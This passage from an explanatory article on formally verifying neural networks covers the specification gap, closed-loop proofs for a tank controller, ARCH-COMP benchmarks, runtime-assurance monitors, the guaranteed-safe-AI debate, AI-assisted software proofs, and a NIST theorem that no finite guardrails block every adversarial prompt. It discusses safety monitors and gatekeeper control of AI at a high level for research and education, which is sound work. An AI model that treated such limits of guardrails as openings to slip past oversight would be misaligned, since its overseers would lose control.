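where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. To avoid checking every input, the proof treats the features separately and adds a term for how much they interfere with one another.

On a 33-million-weight language model that writes children's stories, the limits were informative for single fully connected layers but useless for the whole model. The interference term was more useful as a training target. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at each unit accounts for about 30% of the total strength. Penalising interference during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description.

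Ordinary verifiers can also check such descriptions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, with provable guarantees. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply these verifiers to the small networks that researchers substitute for a language model's layers to identify features with human labels. They combine a layer and its substitute into one network that computes the difference between their outputs, then bound that difference for all inputs in a region meant to cover rewordings of a sentence.

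For the language model GPT-2, the gap grew in the later layers. Attacks found growing gaps too, so the growth was not just due to a weakness of the verifier. Ladner and Althoff then retrained one substitute with a form of certified training, which reduced the proved limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when the wording changed. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since it predicted a different next word for 21% of the sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym. The verifiers could not compute the effects of rewordings through the whole model, so each proof covers one layer and a region of inputs constructed for that layer alone.

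## Does a proved property amount to safe behaviour?

A verifier proves only the written specification, but people usually want something broader, such as a car that brakes for pedestrians or a pump that never lets a tank run dry. This difference is called the specification gap, and a faster verifier or one with tighter bounds does not narrow it.

### What a specification leaves out

Local robustness, the usual specification for image classifiers, does not require the original label to be correct. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is locally robust at every input, for any perturbation size.

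Local robustness also covers only small changes to each input. If a photographer takes one step to the left, pixels along the edges of objects change by far more than the 8/255 of the brightness range that a typical proof allows, so the new picture lies outside the proved region. Proofs for 10,000 test images cover only a small region around each image and leave the inputs between those regions unverified.

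We would like to prove that a car's camera network recognises every pedestrian, but nobody has a formula over pixel values that picks out the pictures containing pedestrians. An image generator can define the set of pictures instead, as in the aircraft-taxiing benchmark in the 2026 competition. The proof then covers every picture the generator can produce, but a real camera may produce pictures that the generator cannot.

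In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops the software-testing library Hypothesis, separates four levels: the properties we want, the specification, the implementation and reality. There is a gap between each level and the next, and a neural network verifier addresses only the one between the specification and the implementation.

Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks receive distances, angles and speeds, so "the other aircraft is far away and much slower" translates into limits on the inputs. For the networks that estimate leaf area from satellite data, we could require that the estimate is never negative. Such specifications still leave a lot out, since a network that reported a leaf area of 3 for every input would meet this one.

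### A controller and the thing it controls

Suppose the running example, y = σ(2x) − σ(2x−1), controls a pump. Let x be the water level in a tank, from −1 (empty) to 1 (full). Each minute the pump adds y and the users draw off 0.15, so the next level is

x + y − 0.15

We have proved that y > 0, so the pump always adds some water, but the tank can still run dry. At x = −0.6 the pump adds only 0.132, which is too little to stop the level from falling. The network pumps less as the level drops further, so the level falls faster and the tank is empty after about ten minutes.

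A more useful specification is about the level itself, and says that a level starting between −0.4 and 1 stays in that range forever. The slope of y is never steeper than about 0.185 in either direction, so a higher level now always leads to a higher level a minute later. The proof therefore needs to check only the two ends of the range. From −0.4 the next level is −0.382, and from 1 it is 0.9997. Both are inside the range, so any level that starts in the range is still there a minute later, and the same argument applies to every later minute.

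This proof works because it treats the network and the tank together. Bounding them separately puts y between 0.149 and 0.245 on this range and the next level anywhere from about −0.401 to 1.095, so the tank appears able to overflow. That calculation pairs the highest level with the strongest pumping, which never happen together. Interval arithmetic can likewise combine values inside a network that never occur together.

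This kind of proof is generally called closed-loop verification. Akinwande and colleagues call a system safe if every path from the allowed starting states reaches a goal and no path enters a forbidden state on the way. Some tools carry a set of possible states forward through time. Others encode the network and the equations of motion as one large optimisation problem, which is more precise but does not scale to large networks. Akinwande and colleagues' method, CLIPPER, combines all the time steps into one graph and applies branch and bound to it. It can split either a hidden unit or a state of the machine, and it tracks how quantities at different times depend on each other. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but still describe scale as the central obstacle, because the best solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and equations of real autonomous machines.

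The yearly ARCH-COMP event compares such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round for neural network controllers, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on 12 benchmarks. The organisers run all the tools on the same hardware but do not rank them.

| Benchmark | Controller | Starting states | What to prove |
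|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | five layers of 20 units | gap of 79 to 100 metres, own speed 30 to 30.2 metres per second | the car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows down |
| Cart on a spring | three hidden layers of 20 sigmoid units, tanh output | four quantities, each in a range 0.02 or 0.03 wide | the cart reaches a target region within 5 seconds |
| Simple model of a car | one hidden layer of 500 units | four quantities, each in a range 0.01 or 0.05 wide | the car reaches a target region within 10 seconds |

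These networks are tiny by VNN-COMP standards, and the starting regions are small. The proofs are difficult because they must follow the system over time, which for the cart means ten decisions in a row, one every half second. Any looseness in the bounds after one decision widens the set of states the tool must consider for the next.

The tools combine methods from both fields. CROWN-Reach bounds the network between linear functions, as CROWN does, and passes the result to Flow*, which handles the equations of motion and is also used by Verisig. CORA first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it repeats that run with guaranteed bounds, because numerical errors make an ordinary simulation unsound.

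### The proof is about the model

A closed-loop proof applies to the real machine only as far as the equations describe it. In the tank example, we assumed a demand of exactly 0.15. The same proof works if demand varies from minute to minute between 0.15 and 0.168. But at a steady demand of 0.17, a tank that starts at −0.4 runs dry in less than half an hour, even though the proof contains no mistake.

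The ARCH-COMP benchmarks make similar assumptions. The cruise-control model has no hills or wet roads, and the driver ahead brakes with a command of −2, about a quarter of what hard braking on a dry road can reach. A benchmark based on an aircraft warning system assumes the other aircraft keeps to a constant horizontal path. The model car's acceleration includes an unknown disturbance, but only up to 0.0001. The tools also do not all analyse the same system, since immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, whereas in the benchmarks it acts only at fixed intervals.

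Engineers can widen these assumptions, for example by allowing a range of braking strengths, but a wider range makes the proof harder and the guaranteed behaviour more cautious. They can also check the assumptions while the system is running. If the level in the tank falls by more than the model allows, the proof no longer applies and an alarm should sound.

### A simple monitor beside a complicated network

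Engineers can pair the network with a small program that takes over when necessary, instead of proving anything about the network itself. Lui Sha developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, and engineers now often call it runtime assurance. The F-16 fighter has such a system for human pilots, which takes control if it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

For the tank, suppose the pump can add at most 0.3 a minute and cannot run backwards, and demand always lies between 0.05 and 0.2. The monitor uses three rules:

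- Between −0.7 and 0.7, the network controls the pump.
- Below −0.7, the pump runs at full power.
- Above 0.7, the pump stays off.

While the network is in control, the level can fall by at most 0.2 or rise by at most 0.25 in a minute, so it cannot get below −0.9 or above 0.95. Below −0.7, the full pump raises the level by at least 0.1 a minute, and above 0.7, the level falls by at least 0.05 a minute. A tank that starts between −0.9 and 0.95 therefore stays in that range. The proof does not use the network's weights, so it also holds for the spiked network and for a network with a trillion weights.

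The monitor reduces performance. With a demand of 0.15 and a start between −0.4 and 0.7, the two-unit network on its own would let the tank fill almost to the top, so the monitor would keep switching the pump off at 0.7. A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be a separate, verified controller.

More fundamentally, the monitor has to recognise danger by itself. In a tank, one sensor is enough for this, but a monitor that overrides a camera-based neural network whenever it misses a pedestrian has to detect pedestrians itself, which was the original problem. A radar that measures the distance to any solid object may be enough to prevent collisions, because the specification then concerns a physical quantity again. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* described a certified combination of main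 controller, monitor and backup controller as one goal of a research programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation has some of the strictest rules for safety-critical software. Under the standard DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code and its tests, and for critical software they also measure how much of the code the tests execute. Under a 2011 supplement, DO-333, formal proofs can replace some of the tests. These rules do not fit a trained network well, because nobody can trace an individual weight to a written requirement, and code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested.

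EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has developed an approach called learning assurance. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and check the trained network's performance and robustness. Formal methods can provide evidence for this, as can testing. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not systems that act on their own. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. A joint group formed in 2019 by the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing a development standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

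This approach relies mainly on a careful process, representative data and tests. It can therefore address questions that a proof about the network does not settle, such as whether the labels were right, but it has the same limits as testing.

### The dispute about guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from small controllers to the most capable AI systems. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provable safety is the only way to keep such systems under control. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Each combines a formal specification of what counts as safe, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that proves the AI's behaviour safe in that model. The tank proof has the same three parts, with "never empty" as the specification and the equation for the level as the world model.

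Under the proposal, a powerful AI system could design a plan or a small controller, and a "gatekeeper" would allow use of that plan or controller only with a proof. The verifier would then have to check only the plan or controller rather than a trillion weights.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to demonstrate this in practice, first under Dalrymple and now under Nora Ammann. It has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less value in paying a separate team to develop the necessary AI skills. The programme moved that team's intended £18 million to its software tools for modelling and proof. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22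 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. Ammann says the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

None of these reasons is that the proofs failed, so the change is not evidence that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. But the cancelled round would have been one of the more direct tests of the idea outside software, where the case for it is still mostly theoretical.

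Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that DNA synthesis machines don't come with a proof that nobody can use them to make smallpox, and drones don't come with a proof that they cannot crash. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so if they were remotely practical, some should already exist. Dickson also objects that the proposal promises far stronger guarantees than structural engineers get from the models they use to estimate loads on a bridge.

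Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the past is a poor guide here, because both the threats and the mathematical ability of AI systems are growing quickly. He also argued that people should design systems so that their safety can be proved, rather than try to prove things about systems that weren't designed for it. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, but programmers can easily write programs that obviously do. Restricting a network to non-negative weights similarly makes proofs easy.

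Ammann proposes handling imperfect models by building uncertainty into them. A specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and the model would include causes to which nobody can assign a probability. The tank proof that allows a range of demands is a simple example. This makes a guarantee less likely to overstate what is known, but it still relies on someone having thought of every important cause. If a pipe bursts and the model has no pipes, even a wider range of demands may not cover the effect.

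AI systems can help write world models, but not yet reliably. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had language models turn descriptions of situations into formal models. Of 135 formal models of games, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. The language models tended to add structure that the game descriptions did not support, and in open-ended situations most of them left out structure that belonged there, such as a person or group with a stake in the outcome. A correct planner cannot make up for such errors, because it calculates safety from the faulty model.

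Smith (2026) makes a more general objection in *The Guarantee Is a Chimera*, arguing that we cannot guarantee that a person will never cross a red line, and that we cannot guarantee it of neural networks for the same reasons. This is too strong for a fixed network and a precise line. The running example provably never crosses y = 0 between −1 and 1, whereas nobody can write down a person's weights and calculate bounds on the person's behaviour. The comparison is much better for a language model and a line such as "never help anyone cause serious harm", because there is no formula for that line and no verifier that works on a model that large.

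The two sides disagree mostly about how much of the world people can usefully formalise. The evidence supports the advocates on software and on machines with simple, well-measured physics, but it supports the critics on harms that depend on biology or on how people react, where nobody has yet produced a model precise enough to support a proof.

### Cheap proofs about software

Proofs about ordinary software have become far easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's project with the company Theorem, its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years.

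The method starts from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned each test into a specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not cover them all. The proofs also rule out memory errors, a common source of security holes.

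The proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read them, because Rocq checks each step. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that lets certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

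A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, one family of processors, and don't carry over to the same library compiled for another family, because the instructions are different. The specifications come from the fuzz tests, so a proof does not cover a function that the tests never call.

The project had specifications to work with because "never misuse memory" means the same thing for every program. For zlib, a compression method in the Linux kernel, Claude could also prove that the code follows the method's published standard. A trained network has no such standard. We could prove that the program running the spiked network never misuses memory, which would be useful, but the network's output would still fall to −0.756 at x = 0.3005 because the spike is in the weights, which the program treats as data.

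Even for ordinary code, specifications are often wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three AI systems to examine CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications, and found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications. Proving that code meets a wrong specification can give false confidence. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Ammann expects the same and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases.

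Tegmark's more recent proposal, in *Provably Safe AI* (2025), avoids the problem of verifying a trained network by not deploying one. AI systems would instead write ordinary programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, which he calls vericoding. At the time, the success rate was 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and his team was applying the idea to the messaging app Signal. This can work for a messaging app because its designers can write down what it should do. It would work for pedestrian detection only if someone could turn what a network has learned into an ordinary program, and even then the proof would need a specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Tegmark conjectures that people will be able to extract a larger share of a network's knowledge in this form as networks become more intelligent.

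### Does a theorem rule out guarantees?

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. These guardrails include filters on the training data, training that teaches a model to refuse, and separate programs that check its output. The theorem is about a different kind of system from those that verifiers check, so it does not rule out the guarantees they provide.

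*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's form of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which every checker misses some true statement. Arguments of this kind need an unlimited supply of statements, so that a fixed set of rules always leaves some out of reach. NIST finds this supply in human language, which offers effectively limitless ways to hide a harmful request. A system that refuses every prompt is perfectly secure, so any such theorem must also assume that the system remains useful.

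A fixed feed-forward network running on a computer has only finitely many possible inputs, so an argument that relies on an unlimited number of them does not apply. The one-line proof that y > 0 for the two-unit network covers every x from −1 to 1, so no attacker can find an exception in that range. Gödel's theorem does not invalidate this proof any more than it invalidates the proof that the square of a real number is never negative.

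The theorem is relevant to a system that must accept any text and refuse harmful requests, where "harmful" has no exact definition. For such systems, NIST recommends continuously searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make each new attack cost more than attackers can afford, since nobody can prove that no attacks exist.
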